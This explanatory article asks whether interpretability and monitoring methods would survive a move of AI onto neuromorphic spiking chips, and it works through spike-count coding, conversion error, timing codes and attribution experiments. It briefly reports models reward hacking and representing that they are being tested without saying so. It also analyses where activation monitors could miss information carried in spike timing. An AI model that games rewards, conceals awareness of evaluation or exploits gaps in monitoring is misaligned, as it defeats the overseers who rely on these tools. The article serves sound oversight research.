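# Would interpretability and oversight methods survive a shift to neuromorphic hardware?

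## What the methods need and what neuromorphic hardware changes

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Safety researchers want this because a model's answers can look fine even when the process behind them is flawed, and because someone who can see the process may be able to correct it. Researchers developed almost all the methods in use on one kind of model, the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT and Claude), running on conventional digital chips, mainly graphics processors (GPUs).

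Neuromorphic hardware is a family of chips modeled on nervous systems. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) describes three features that set these chips apart. Memory sits beside computation, so data travels less. Units communicate by sparse spikes, which are all-or-nothing events whose timing can carry information. Learning can happen locally on the chip while the system runs. The main attraction is low energy use. If AI moved onto such chips, the numbers that interpretability methods use might no longer exist in the same form, or might differ from one chip to the next. No published experiment appears to have tested the standard tools on a large spiking model on a neuromorphic chip, so we have to infer the answer from related evidence, which requires knowing fairly exactly what each tool does.

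### The methods

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights (values set in training), adds up the products and outputs a number called its activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, written $h$ here. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going into Claude and the words coming out.

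A transformer has a convenient place to look for them. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. Each layer $\ell$ contains an attention module, which mostly moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. Both add their output to the stream:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

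The vector at any layer is the sum of the initial token vector and everything earlier modules have added to it. Barez and colleagues name this additive flow as one of the properties that make transformers unusually easy to analyze. It comes from the transformer architecture, so other kinds of networks may not have it.

A **linear probe** is a weighted sum of activations, $s = w \cdot h$, used to detect whether a concept is present. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without the concept, fit $w$ to separate the two groups, and then count a score above some threshold as a detection. This works to the extent that the model represents the concept as a direction in activation space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Probes succeed on many models and concepts,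 but researchers have also found features that no single direction captures.

An **activation monitor** is a probe or similar detector that runs while the model is in use. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes a recent example in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Its researchers found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a good score by cheating on the task. They then trained probes that detect this signal in real time.

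Probes find only what someone has thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** starts without labels. It is a small network that rewrites $h$ as a few active features out of a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $f$ holds the feature strengths, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Training makes $\hat h$ resemble $h$ and penalizes having many features active at once. The usual reason for doing this is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has units, so single units respond to unrelated things.

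Some researchers dispute the premise that single neurons are hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to its architecture. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single MLP neurons in open language models as ready-made tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they steered behavior about as well as trained methods. This dispute matters for spiking hardware because a spiking network applies a threshold to each neuron separately, which singles out individual neurons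 as meaningful axes. A residual stream has no natural axes, since rotating it and adjusting the weights to match leaves the computation unchanged. If single neurons are mostly interpretable, an observer who can record them may have less need for a dictionary. However, both works concern ordinary networks, so extending their findings to spiking ones is a guess.

A **steering vector** changes the model's state. Researchers find a direction $d$, for instance by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. While the model runs, they replace $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For example, adding or removing a single direction in the residual stream makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that finding such a direction does not rule out other representations of refusal in the model.

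**Activation patching** tests whether particular activations affect a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and observes whether the output changes. If a probe detects "Paris" at layer 12 but overwriting layer 12 doesn't change the answer, the probe found information that the model was not using at that layer.

**Attribution** scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, often using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a related reading method, the Jacobian lens. It averages matrices of these gradients over many token positions to produce one linear map per layer, which translates intermediate activations into concepts. A GPU computes the gradients almost exactly, but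 Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions still contribute very noisy ones, which corrupt the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding them.

The newest methods for reading activations produce sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method turned up cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so in its output.

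### How well they work today

On ordinary hardware, the methods are useful but nobody relies on them alone. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team spent years aiming at a full account of neural network mechanisms, and now favors research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that black-box monitoring, which reads only a model's outputs and written reasoning, may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. This makes white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly, more urgent. But according to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, Anthropic considers its white-box methods too unreliable to be the main line of defense, though they already help find problems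 that black-box monitoring may miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly.

A method should therefore count as surviving the shift to neuromorphic hardware if it works about as well there as on a GPU, which is a modest standard. If a probe fails on a neuromorphic chip, it might also have failed on the same model simulated on a GPU, so only a comparison of the two would show that the hardware was at fault.

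### Five requirements

All these methods presuppose things about the machine that GPU users rarely have to think about.

*Readable state.* The methods need the network's internal state as a vector of numbers, $h$. On a GPU, $h$ is stored in memory and a line of code can copy it out. A monitor needs to read $h$ continuously, as fast as the model runs, while an experimenter can wait for it.

*Comparable state.* A probe trained on one set of activations works on another only if the same values still represent the same things. Suppose a linear probe has weights $w$, and a chip produces $h + \varepsilon$ where the training data had $h$. The probe's score becomes $w \cdot h + w \cdot \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise that varies independently between runs, averaging over several runs or tokens reduces the error. If $\varepsilon$ is a constant offset specific to one chip, averaging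 doesn't remove it, but the operator can measure the shift in the score and adjust the threshold. If the error depends on $h$, for example because some units on that chip respond too strongly, someone may have to refit the probe for every chip.

Steering and patching need writable state, because they change values inside the network in the middle of a computation. A chip could easily offer good recording without any way to make these changes.

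Gradient-based attribution needs derivatives of the model or an acceptable substitute. Fitting a probe or a sparse autoencoder does not, because training uses gradients through the tool itself, on recorded activations. It therefore requires no access to the model beyond a readout of those activations.

Every trained tool depends on fixed weights, because it is fitted to the network as it was when the researcher collected the data. A GPU model keeps its weights until somebody updates it. If a chip learns during use or its analog weights drift, a monitor trained on it may gradually become invalid.

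| Method | Readable | Comparable | Writable | Gradients | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Activation monitor | yes, continuously | yes | no | no | yes, for the whole deployment |
| Sparse autoencoder | yes | yes | only to test a feature's effect | no | yes |
| Steering vector | to find the direction | yes | yes, during use | no | yes |
| Activation patching | yes | between the two runs | yes | no | during the experiment |
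| Gradient attribution | yes | no | no | yes | during the run |
| Jacobian lens | yes | yes | no | to build it | yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | yes | yes | no | through copies of the model, in training | yes |

Gradient attribution needs derivatives, but it can work on a chip unlike any other because it explains one run at a time. Probes don't need derivatives, but they can't tolerate such differences between chips. Natural language autoencoders are probably the hardest to build, because they start from trainable copies of the target model. Those copies could run on a GPU if the model has a faithful GPU version.

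### Spiking neurons

The standard spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps an internal running total, the membrane potential $u$, and updates it at each tick $t$:

$$u[t] = \beta\,u[t-1] + \sum_j w_j\,s_j[t] - \theta\,s[t-1]$$

$$s[t] = 1 \text{ if } u[t] \ge \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, makes the old total leak away. The sum adds the weight $w_j$ of every input neuron that has just spiked. When the total reaches the threshold $\theta$ the neuron emits a spike, and the last term then subtracts $\theta$ from the total. (Other versions reset the potential to zero, or use continuous time.)

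With $\beta = 0.9$, $\theta = 1$ and a steady input of 0.4 per tick, the potential goes 0.40, 0.76, 1.08, and the neuron fires. After the subtraction it goes 0.38, 0.74, 1.06, and the neuron fires again. Someone recording spikes sees 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The output is 0 at both the first and second ticks, but someone recording the potential can also see that the neuron is much closer to firing at the second.

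Researchers therefore have to choose what counts as "the activation" of such a neuron. They can use the potential or the spike count over a window, here two spikes in six ticks. The count is an ordinary number that a probe could read, but it is coarse because a window of $T$ ticks allows only $T + 1$ different counts. If the network uses a timing code, in which the moment or the order of spikes also carries information, the count discards that information.

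Gradients are also a problem. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is undefined at the threshold and zero elsewhere. Researchers get around this with surrogate gradients, which leave the spike unchanged when the network runs forward but treat the jump as a smooth slope when derivatives are computed. Networks trained this way can perform well, but surrogate gradients may not explain their behavior faithfully.

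### Three hardware families

**Digital event-driven chips** store membrane potentials and weights as digital numbers and compute mostly when a spike or other change arrives. Examples are Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, from the Dresden company Sparxity (called SpiNNcloud until October 2026). Loihi 2 has circuits designed for programmable spiking neurons, and its spikes can carry an integer instead of only signaling that a neuron fired. SpiNNaker2 is closer to a collection of small general-purpose processors, with 152 Arm cores on each chip. Kudithipudi and colleagues put the largest multi-chip systems at 1.15 billion neurons for Loihi 2 and 5.2 billion for SpiNNaker2. Because the state is digital, it can in principle be copied exactly, but reading it off the chip quickly is a separate problem.

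**Mixed-signal spiking chips** integrate a neuron's inputs in analog circuits. The membrane potential is a voltage on a capacitor, the leak is a current, and only the spikes travel digitally, typically as short messages that contain a neuron's address. Examples include Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-1 and SynSense's DYNAP-SE2, which Kudithipudi and colleagues list at 3.9 million and 1,024 neurons, respectively. The address messages make spikes comparatively easy to record, but the membrane potential can be read as a number only if the designers added a converter to measure it. Small differences between transistors also make each neuron behave slightly differently.

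**Analog in-memory computing** needs no spikes at all. It speeds up the operation that dominates ordinary neural networks, multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights. Each weight is the electrical conductance $G_{ij}$ of a device at a crossing in a grid of wires. The chip applies the inputs as voltages $V_i$, each device passes a current $G_{ij}V_i$, and the currents add up along the shared wire:

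$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

The device may be a memristor, whose resistance the operator can set, or a flash memory cell, where trapped charge controls the current. Pairs of devices represent negative weights. In most designs a converter turns $I_j$ back into a digital number before the next layer. An observer can read this number, which is very similar to an ordinary activation but less exact.

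### Model and hardware are separate choices

Spiking networks and unusual chips can be used separately, though people often speak of neuromorphic AI as if they always came together. A spiking network can run on a GPU, and much research on spiking networks is done that way. Every potential and spike is then available in memory, runs are repeatable within the limits of GPU arithmetic, and the weights stay fixed, so only the form of the state is new. An ordinary transformer can also run on an analog in-memory chip. It keeps its familiar residual stream, and a probe from the GPU version may need only adjustment, but because of noise and drift, runs may not be comparable and the weights may not stay fixed.

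A GPU experiment with a spiking network is thus evidence only about spike coding, and a measurement of memristor noise under a transformer is evidence only about devices. The hardest combination is a spiking model that learns during use on a mixed-signal chip, where all five requirements are in question at once. Finding that the model or the chip causes little trouble on its own would not show that the two together cause little trouble.

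### How far the shift has gone

In late October 2026, Sparxity (2026) announced a multi-million-dollar installation at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the system, called JUBIS, has 656,640 processing cores, or 4,320 chips at 152 cores each. *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026) gives the company's own totals of 70,000 chips built, 12 racks deployed and 30 customers. Sparxity claims that JUBIS improves sparse solvers (programs for equations in which most coefficients are zero), the energy use of machine learning, and optimization time. The company now markets "sparse" computing and is expanding into running AI models in general, so a rack of its chips is not necessarily running spiking networks.

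Commercial spiking networks can be tiny. Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026) describes a robotic fingertip with a 2.8 by 2.6 millimeter chip, on which about 200 spiking neurons distinguish paper, plastic, foam and wood with 98% accuracy. A network that small hardly needs a sparse autoencoder and poses little risk of harm from scheming.

As far as the public record shows, neither deployment runs a frontier language model with spiking neurons, and no safety monitor currently depends on a neuromorphic chip. But current deployments may be a poor guide to how much warning there would be before a shift. Kudithipudi and colleagues compare the breakthrough the field hopes for with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and note that AlexNet ran on two GPUs.

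## Formal results on when spikes carry the same information as activations

A spike count is the closest thing a spiking neuron has to an activation, and for the simplest neuron one can prove how close it is. Take the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and remove the leak ($\beta = 1$). Start its potential at zero and apply the same input $x$ at each of $T$ steps, with $x$ between 0 and the threshold $\theta$. By the end the neuron has accumulated $Tx$ and has lost $\theta$ for each of its $N$ spikes, so the potential holds a remainder

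$$r = Tx - \theta N$$

This remainder stays below $\theta$, because no single input exceeds $\theta$ and one spike is always enough to bring the potential back under the threshold. It can't fall below zero either. So $N$ is the number of whole thresholds that fit into $Tx$:

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{Tx}{\theta} \right\rfloor, \qquad \frac{\theta N}{T} = x - \frac{r}{T}$$

Multiplying the spike count by $\theta/T$ therefore gives an estimate of $x$ that is never too high and is too low by less than $\theta/T$. Halving this error bound takes twice as many steps. With $x = 0.37$ and $\theta = 1$, the neuron receives a total input of 2.96 over eight steps and fires twice, so the estimate is 0.25. Over 32 steps it receives 11.84 and fires 11 times, so the estimate is 0.34.

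Two simple methods reduce this error. Starting the potential at $\theta/2$ makes the neuron round to the nearest count instead of rounding down, so eight steps give three spikes and an estimate of 0.375. An observer who can read the potential at the end can calculate $x$ exactly as $(\theta N + r)/T$.

Negative inputs produce no spikes, and inputs above $\theta$ produce the maximum of one spike per step. The spike count therefore approximates a ReLU with a ceiling, which is why most of the theory concerns ReLU networks.

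### Consequences for probes and steering

A linear probe adds up many such estimates. If each of them is off by at most $\theta/T$, the probe's score is off by at most

$$\frac{\theta}{T}\sum_i |w_i|$$

*Temporal Misalignment in ANN-SNN Conversion and Its Mitigation via Probabilistic Spiking Neurons* (Bojković and colleagues, 2025) proves the same bound for the input to a network's next layer, which, like a probe, is a set of weighted sums. (ANN and SNN stand for artificial and spiking neural network.) The proof covers a special neuron that fires at random, and it assumes that no activation exceeds the threshold.

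The bound is pessimistic. Suppose $\theta = 1$, $T = 32$, and a probe reads 1,000 neurons, half with weight $+0.1$ and half with weight $-0.1$. The bound allows an error of 3.1, but if the remainders behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and $\theta$, the typical error is about 0.03. The error could come close to the bound only if the remainders were correlated with the probe's weights.

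Steering is harder because spikes can't be added in fractions, so the natural approach is to change the neuron's input. Adding 0.05 at each of eight steps to a neuron with $x = 0.30$ raises the total from 2.4 to 2.8. The neuron still fires twice, so the estimate doesn't change. With $x = 0.37$, the total rises from 2.96 to 3.36 and the neuron fires a third time, which raises the estimate by 0.125, more than twice the amount added per step. Across a large group of neurons with evenly spread remainders, 40% gain a spike, so the average estimate rises by $0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.05$, which matches the intended change.

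That argument holds only if the remainders are spread out, which a designer can't take for granted. Random firing removes this condition. BojWu and colleagues' neurons first collect all their input, then fire with a probability that depends on how much potential and how many steps remain. The expected count then exactly matches the activation (clipped at the threshold), whatever the distribution of activations, so a small change in activation shifts the expected output of even a single neuron. The count varies somewhat between runs, but it is always one of the two whole numbers around the true value.

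### Converting a whole network

These results matter in practice because engineers often obtain a spiking network by conversion. They train an ordinary network and copy its weights into a spiking network of the same layout, so that spike counts stand in for activations. Rueckauer, Lungu and colleagues (2016), in *Theory and Tools for the Conversion*, supplied the first theory of why this works. Write $\bar{a}_\ell$ for the vector of estimates (count times $\theta/T$) in layer $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ for the potentials after any reset. Averaging the leak-free update equation over $T$ steps gives

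$$\bar{a}_\ell = W_\ell\,\bar{a}_{\ell-1} + b_\ell - \frac{u_\ell[T] - u_\ell[0]}{T}$$

Apart from the last term, this is the equation of an ordinary layer whose units are active. If the potentials stay bounded, the last term shrinks as $T$ grows. *Optimal ANN-SNN Conversion for Fast and Accurate Inference* (2021) extends the match to ReLU networks of any depth in the limit of infinite time.

When a spiking network runs for a finite time, each layer passes its error to the next, multiplied by the next layer's weights. Rueckauer and colleagues use this to explain why firing rates deteriorate in higher layers. A probe fitted to the spike counts only requires those counts to be informative, but the accumulated error from earlier layers matters for a probe carried over from the original GPU model, which requires the counts to match the original activations at that depth.

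A neuron also loses information if each spike resets its potential to zero instead of subtracting $\theta$, because the reset discards whatever exceeded the threshold. With $\theta = 1$, inputs of 0.34 and 0.49 both make the neuron fire on every third step. Rueckauer and colleagues show that longer runs do not remove this error, so a count-based probe could never tell the two inputs apart.

*Optimal ANN-SNN Conversion for High-accuracy and Ultra-low-latency Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Fang and colleagues, 2023) breaks the conversion error into three parts. Two of these are quantization error, which is the rounding described above, and clipping error, which comes from activations above the ceiling. Raising the ceiling reduces clipping but makes the rounding coarser. In one layer of an image network that Rueckauer and colleagues measured, the largest activation was 23.16, while 99.9% of nonzero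 activations lay below 6.83. With a ceiling of 23.16, each spike in a 32-step window represents 0.72. A ceiling of 6.83 lowers that to 0.21 but clips the rare larger values, which a safety researcher may well care about.

Their third part, unevenness error, is the troublesome one. In an example from Bu and colleagues, a neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 receives two inputs over five steps. One has weight $2$ and fires three times, and the other has weight $-2$ and fires twice. The ordinary network's output would be 0.4, which corresponds to two spikes in five steps.

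| First input fires at steps | Second input fires at steps | Output spikes | Potential left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 4 | −2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

The input counts are the same in every row. When the positive spikes come first, the neuron fires too often before the negative ones arrive, and they can't cancel spikes it has already fired. The usual proofs exclude this by assuming that the potential ends up between 0 and $\theta$, as *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (2026) does. The second row violates that assumption. *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error through Residual Membrane Potential* (2023) sorts such errors into four cases and identifies them as the cause of the mismatch that remains after better training has addressed clipping and quantization errors.

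Spikes and leftover potential add up to 2 in every row, so an observer who can read the potential can still recover the ideal value. But the next layer received four spikes, or one, rather than that value. Correcting the count therefore improves the observer's estimate of the original model's activation but makes it a less accurate description of what the spiking model is doing.

Bu and colleagues prove two theorems about avoiding these errors. Both start from an ordinary network trained with a staircase-shaped activation function in place of ReLU. If the number of stairs equals the number of time steps, the estimated conversion error, which leaves out unevenness, is zero. If the two numbers differ, starting the potential at half the threshold makes the expected error zero, provided the inputs are spread evenly within each stair. The first theorem also relies on coarsening the original network,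 whose activations take only a handful of values, so a probe on the GPU version would read the same coarse numbers.

Recent conversions of language models use a different code. *LAS* (Chen, Song and Sun, 2025) converts models of up to 66 billion parameters, using 16 time steps. The largest, OPT-66B, stayed within three points of the original on seven standard tests. The paper calls the method lossless, which is a slight overstatement because the score on one test fell by 1.7 points. A plain spike count over 16 steps could hardly represent a language model's activations, which include extreme outliers. In *LAS*, a spike's value halves with each step, so a basic spike at step 1 is worth eight times one at step 4, and neurons can also fire spikes of several sizes. The number of spikes alone therefore has little relation to the activation, but someone who knows the scheme can closely approximate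 the activation with a single weighted sum.

### Leak and the order of spikes

Most spiking networks trained from scratch have leaky neurons, for which the simple equivalence does not hold even when the input is constant. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\theta = 1$, a steady input of 0.09 drives the potential toward $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$, which is below the threshold, so the neuron never spikes. Without the leak, the same input would produce nine spikes in 100 steps.

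When inputs change over time, a leak makes their order matter. For example, a neuron with leak factor 0.5 and threshold 1 might receive spikes from neuron A with weight 0.5 and from neuron B with weight 0.8.

- A, then B: the potential rises to 0.5, decays to 0.25, and reaches $0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05$. The neuron fires.
- B, then A: the potential rises to 0.8, decays to 0.4, and reaches $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$. The neuron stays silent.

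A and B each fired once in both cases, so the count vector is $(1, 1)$ in each. No method that uses only this vector can distinguish the two cases, whether it is a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder or a much larger network.

Probes can still recover the order of A and B. In the next layer the order has become a count, since the receiving neuron fired once or not at all, and a count-based probe placed there would work. A linear probe can also read the order directly if it has a separate weight for each neuron at each step. In this example, the weights 0.25 and 0.5 for A at steps 1 and 2, and 0.4 and 0.8 for B, reproduce the potentials 1.05 and 0.9 exactly. It is still a linear probe, but it needs $T$ numbers per neuron instead of one, and recordings that preserve the timing. In *SVEBI*, De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues average each unit's spikes over time before interpreting them,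 which discards this timing information.

### What timing codes can do

Spike times can carry more information than spike counts, even when the neuron has no leak and its input is constant. The neuron with $x = 0.37$ fires at steps 3 and 6 out of eight. The count of two only places $x$ between 0.25 and 0.375. Because the first spike comes at step 3, three inputs must be enough to reach the threshold, so $x$ is at least 0.333 and the range shrinks to a third of its width. *Time to Spike?* (Nguyen, Araya and colleagues, 2025) shows that a leaky neuron in the first layer of a network with constant input can produce at most $(T^2 + T + 2)/2$ different spike patterns in $T$ steps, compared with $T + 1$ different counts. For eight steps, that is 37 patterns and 9 counts.

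Trained networks may use far fewer patterns than the theoretical maximum. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks to separate two classes of points in a plane and counted the regions of input space that the first layer distinguished. With four neurons and two time steps, the theoretical maximum was 67 regions. The networks had at most 59 before training and at most 12 after it. The task was very easy, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

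In some timing codes, spike counts carry no information. Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, considers a neuron that receives $n$ numbers, each encoded as the time at which one input neuron fires its only spike. The neuron should fire if two of the numbers are equal and stay silent if they are all well apart. One spiking neuron can do this, because two simultaneous spikes push it over its threshold and scattered spikes don't. Maass proves that a network of sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped activation functions) needs about $n/2$ hidden units for the same task. The vector of input spike counts is always $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so a sparse autoencoder trained on these counts could learn nothing about the numbers. Gerstner's *What's Different with Spiking Neurons?* also lists coincidence detection, along with synchrony and fast transients, as a case where spike coding matters.

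The advantage doesn't hold for every task. Maass also shows that spiking neurons with the simplest, step-shaped response to an incoming spike cannot check whether $x_1 + x_2 = x_3$ for numbers encoded in this way, however many are used, whereas three ordinary threshold units can.

A code based on firing times can still be perfectly readable. *Expressivity of Spiking Neural Networks* (Singh, Fono and Kutyniok, 2023) proves that a spiking network in which each neuron fires at most once can reproduce any ReLU network on a bounded range of inputs. The construction is fairly compact, needing seven spiking layers and 47 extra neurons for a three-layer network that is 10 units wide. It represents a number $y$ as a spike at a fixed reference time plus $y$, so subtracting the reference time recovers $y$. A probe could read the vector of firing times instead of activations, and steering would mean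 making spikes earlier or later.

But individual neurons in this model are harder to summarize. A neuron's firing time depends only on the input spikes that arrive before it fires. Take two inputs with weight 1 and no delay, a threshold of 1, and a potential that rises steadily after each input spike. If the inputs fire at times 0 and 0.5, the neuron fires at 0.75, and delaying the second input by a small amount delays the output by half as much. If the second input fires at time 2, it has no influence because the neuron has already fired at time 1. Each set of inputs that arrives before the neuron fires gives a different linear formula for the firing time. Singh and colleagues count up to $2^d - 1$ such formulas for one neuron with $d$ inputs, or 1,023 for ten inputs, whereas a ReLU unit has two. Within each formula the firing time is differentiable, so gradient attribution needs no surrogate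 there, but the explanation can change abruptly from one set of input times to another.

Singh and colleagues assume noiseless neurons in their proof and warn that the network they construct may not be robust to disturbances. Noise doesn't rule out timing codes in general. Maass designs his coincidence detector to tolerate small errors in timing, weights and threshold, and his *Fast sigmoidal networks via spiking neurons* shows that networks of noisy spiking neurons are still universal approximators.

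*On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* (Hundrieser, Tuchel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general result. It treats a network as a mapping from input spike trains to output spike trains. A spiking network can implement any such mapping exactly, provided that the output never depends on future input and the mapping has a finite memory. In the worst case, the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs times the length of the memory, though mappings composed of simple steps need far fewer. This is mostly bad news for an overseer, because the architecture alone doesn't rule out any timing code that meets these two conditions.

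### Which code a trained network uses

A count vector is enough when everything downstream depends only on counts. A designer can guarantee this by making neurons collect the whole output of the previous layer before they start to fire, as BojWu and colleagues do, so that the order in which spikes arrive has no effect. This adds delay, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. Leak-free neurons that fire as spikes arrive meet the condition approximately, and leaky ones may not meet it at all.

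For networks without such a guarantee, the theorems show only what some choice of weights could do, and training might never find those weights. A short time window doesn't by itself imply a timing code. Hundrieser and colleagues argue for timing codes from the speed of biological vision. They reason that if each stage of the brain has only 10 to 15 milliseconds, a neuron can fire at most twice, which seems too few spikes for a count to carry much information. But Bu and colleagues' converted network reached 91.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image test with ten classes, using two time steps, so each neuron's count could only be 0, 1 or 2. Many coarse counts together can evidently carry a lot of information.

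BojWu and colleagues tested this more directly by taking converted image networks and shuffling each neuron's spikes in time after every layer, leaving the counts unchanged. Accuracy rose, especially with few time steps, presumably because shuffling breaks up the arrival orders that cause unevenness error. In these networks, the original spike timing lowered accuracy instead of carrying useful information, which is good news for count-based probes. This is to be expected, since conversion is designed to make counts match activations.

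Networks trained directly on spikes have no such target, and those that process sound, movement or other changing signals could benefit most from spike timing. Nguyen and colleagues note that rigorous theory for such tasks is still lacking. The same shuffling test would work on these networks and would be easy to run, but its result would apply only to the behavior tested. A network could classify the test images by spike counts alone and still use spike order in rare situations missing from the test set.

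## Experiments that explain single predictions of spiking networks

Shuffling spikes tests whether timing matters across a whole data set, but an overseer may want to know why a network gave one answer. Attribution methods address that question by scoring parts of the input, and researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap when the input is an image. The three main attribution experiments on spiking networks all ran in simulation on ordinary computers, not on neuromorphic chips.

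### The gradient of a step

The simplest attribution method for an ordinary network computes the gradient of the output with respect to each input by multiplying derivatives layer by layer. In a spiking network, almost all of these derivatives are zero, as *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains, so the method gives every input a score of zero.

Surrogate gradients fill in a slope around the threshold $\theta$ instead. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, used this one for a neuron with potential $u$:

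$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx 0.3\,\max\left(0,\; 1-\left|\frac{u-\theta}{\theta}\right|\right)$$

It peaks at the threshold and falls to zero at $u = 0$ and $u = 2\theta$. According to *Unveiling the Spatial-temporal Effective Receptive Fields of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), such functions are meant to give nonzero gradients only to neurons near their threshold.

Suppose a neuron with threshold $\theta = 1$ reaches a potential of 1.3, of which input A contributed 0.2, input B 0.4 and other inputs 0.7. The surrogate derivative is 0.21, so A scores $0.2 \times 0.21 = 0.042$ and B scores 0.084. In the real network, removing A's spike leaves 1.1 and the neuron still fires, but removing B's spike leaves 0.9 and it does not fire. Of the two spikes, only B's was needed for the neuron to fire, yet B's score is just twice A's.

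Ordinary gradients can also mislead about large changes, but they are accurate for small ones. In a deterministic spiking network, almost any sufficiently small change has no effect, yet the surrogate gradient indicates one. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) describes the surrogate gradient as the gradient of a "virtual" loss function, which differs from the network's actual loss. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) shows that, for a single neuron, the surrogate equals the derivative of a smoothed neuron that fires at random, with a probability that rises with its potential. Such a neuron would sometimes fail to fire at 1.3, and A's spike would make failure a little less likely, so A would deserve some credit. An explanation built on surrogate gradients therefore describes a smoothed, noisy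 version of the network. It could fairly describe a noisy analog chip if the chip's noise resembled the noise implied by the surrogate.

The mismatch between surrogate and true gradients grows with depth. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes a network of smooth units, which have a true derivative, and finds that surrogates change both the size and the direction of the gradient. Researchers usually rescale heatmaps, so an error in size matters little, but an error in direction changes which inputs rank highest. The analysis concerns weight updates during training, though heatmaps rely on the same chain of derivatives.

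### Spike Activation Maps

Kim and Panda first tried a spiking version of Grad-CAM, a standard method that makes heatmaps by weighting the channels of an image network's layer according to their gradients for a chosen class. They got nearly uniform heatmaps, which they attribute to approximation errors accumulating across layers.

Their alternative, the Spike Activation Map (SAM), uses no gradients. It rests on a finding from biology that spikes close together are more likely to make the next neuron fire. For each neuron at time $t$, SAM adds up the neuron's earlier spikes, at times $t'$, with a weight that decays with age. It then sums these scores over all channels $k$ at the same image position, counting only neurons that are spiking now:

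$$N_k(t) = \sum_{t'} e^{-\gamma (t-t')}, \qquad M(t) = \sum_k N_k(t)\, s_k[t]$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a neuron that fires at step 10 scores 1.20 if it also fired at steps 7, 8 and 9, and 0.28 if its earlier spikes were at steps 1, 4 and 7.

Kim and Panda tested SAM on VGG11, an 11-layer image network, using Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes. They trained one spiking network directly, with 30 time steps, and converted another from an ordinary network, with 500 time steps. To measure quality, they compared each SAM heatmap with a Grad-CAM heatmap from an ordinary network and kept the closest match over all time steps. The directly trained network's heatmaps were closer to the Grad-CAM heatmaps at every layer examined, and they concluded that such networks are more interpretable. This doesn't follow, because two networks can classify the same picture using different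 parts of it, so a spiking network's heatmap may be correct and still differ from the ordinary network's.

SAM also ignores the class label, so it produces the same map whether one asks "why a lion?" or "why not a dog?". Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need gradients, which chips that only run networks have no circuits to compute. Kim and Panda argue that SAM would need only some memory for spike intervals and a lookup table for the exponential.

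### Temporal Spike Attribution

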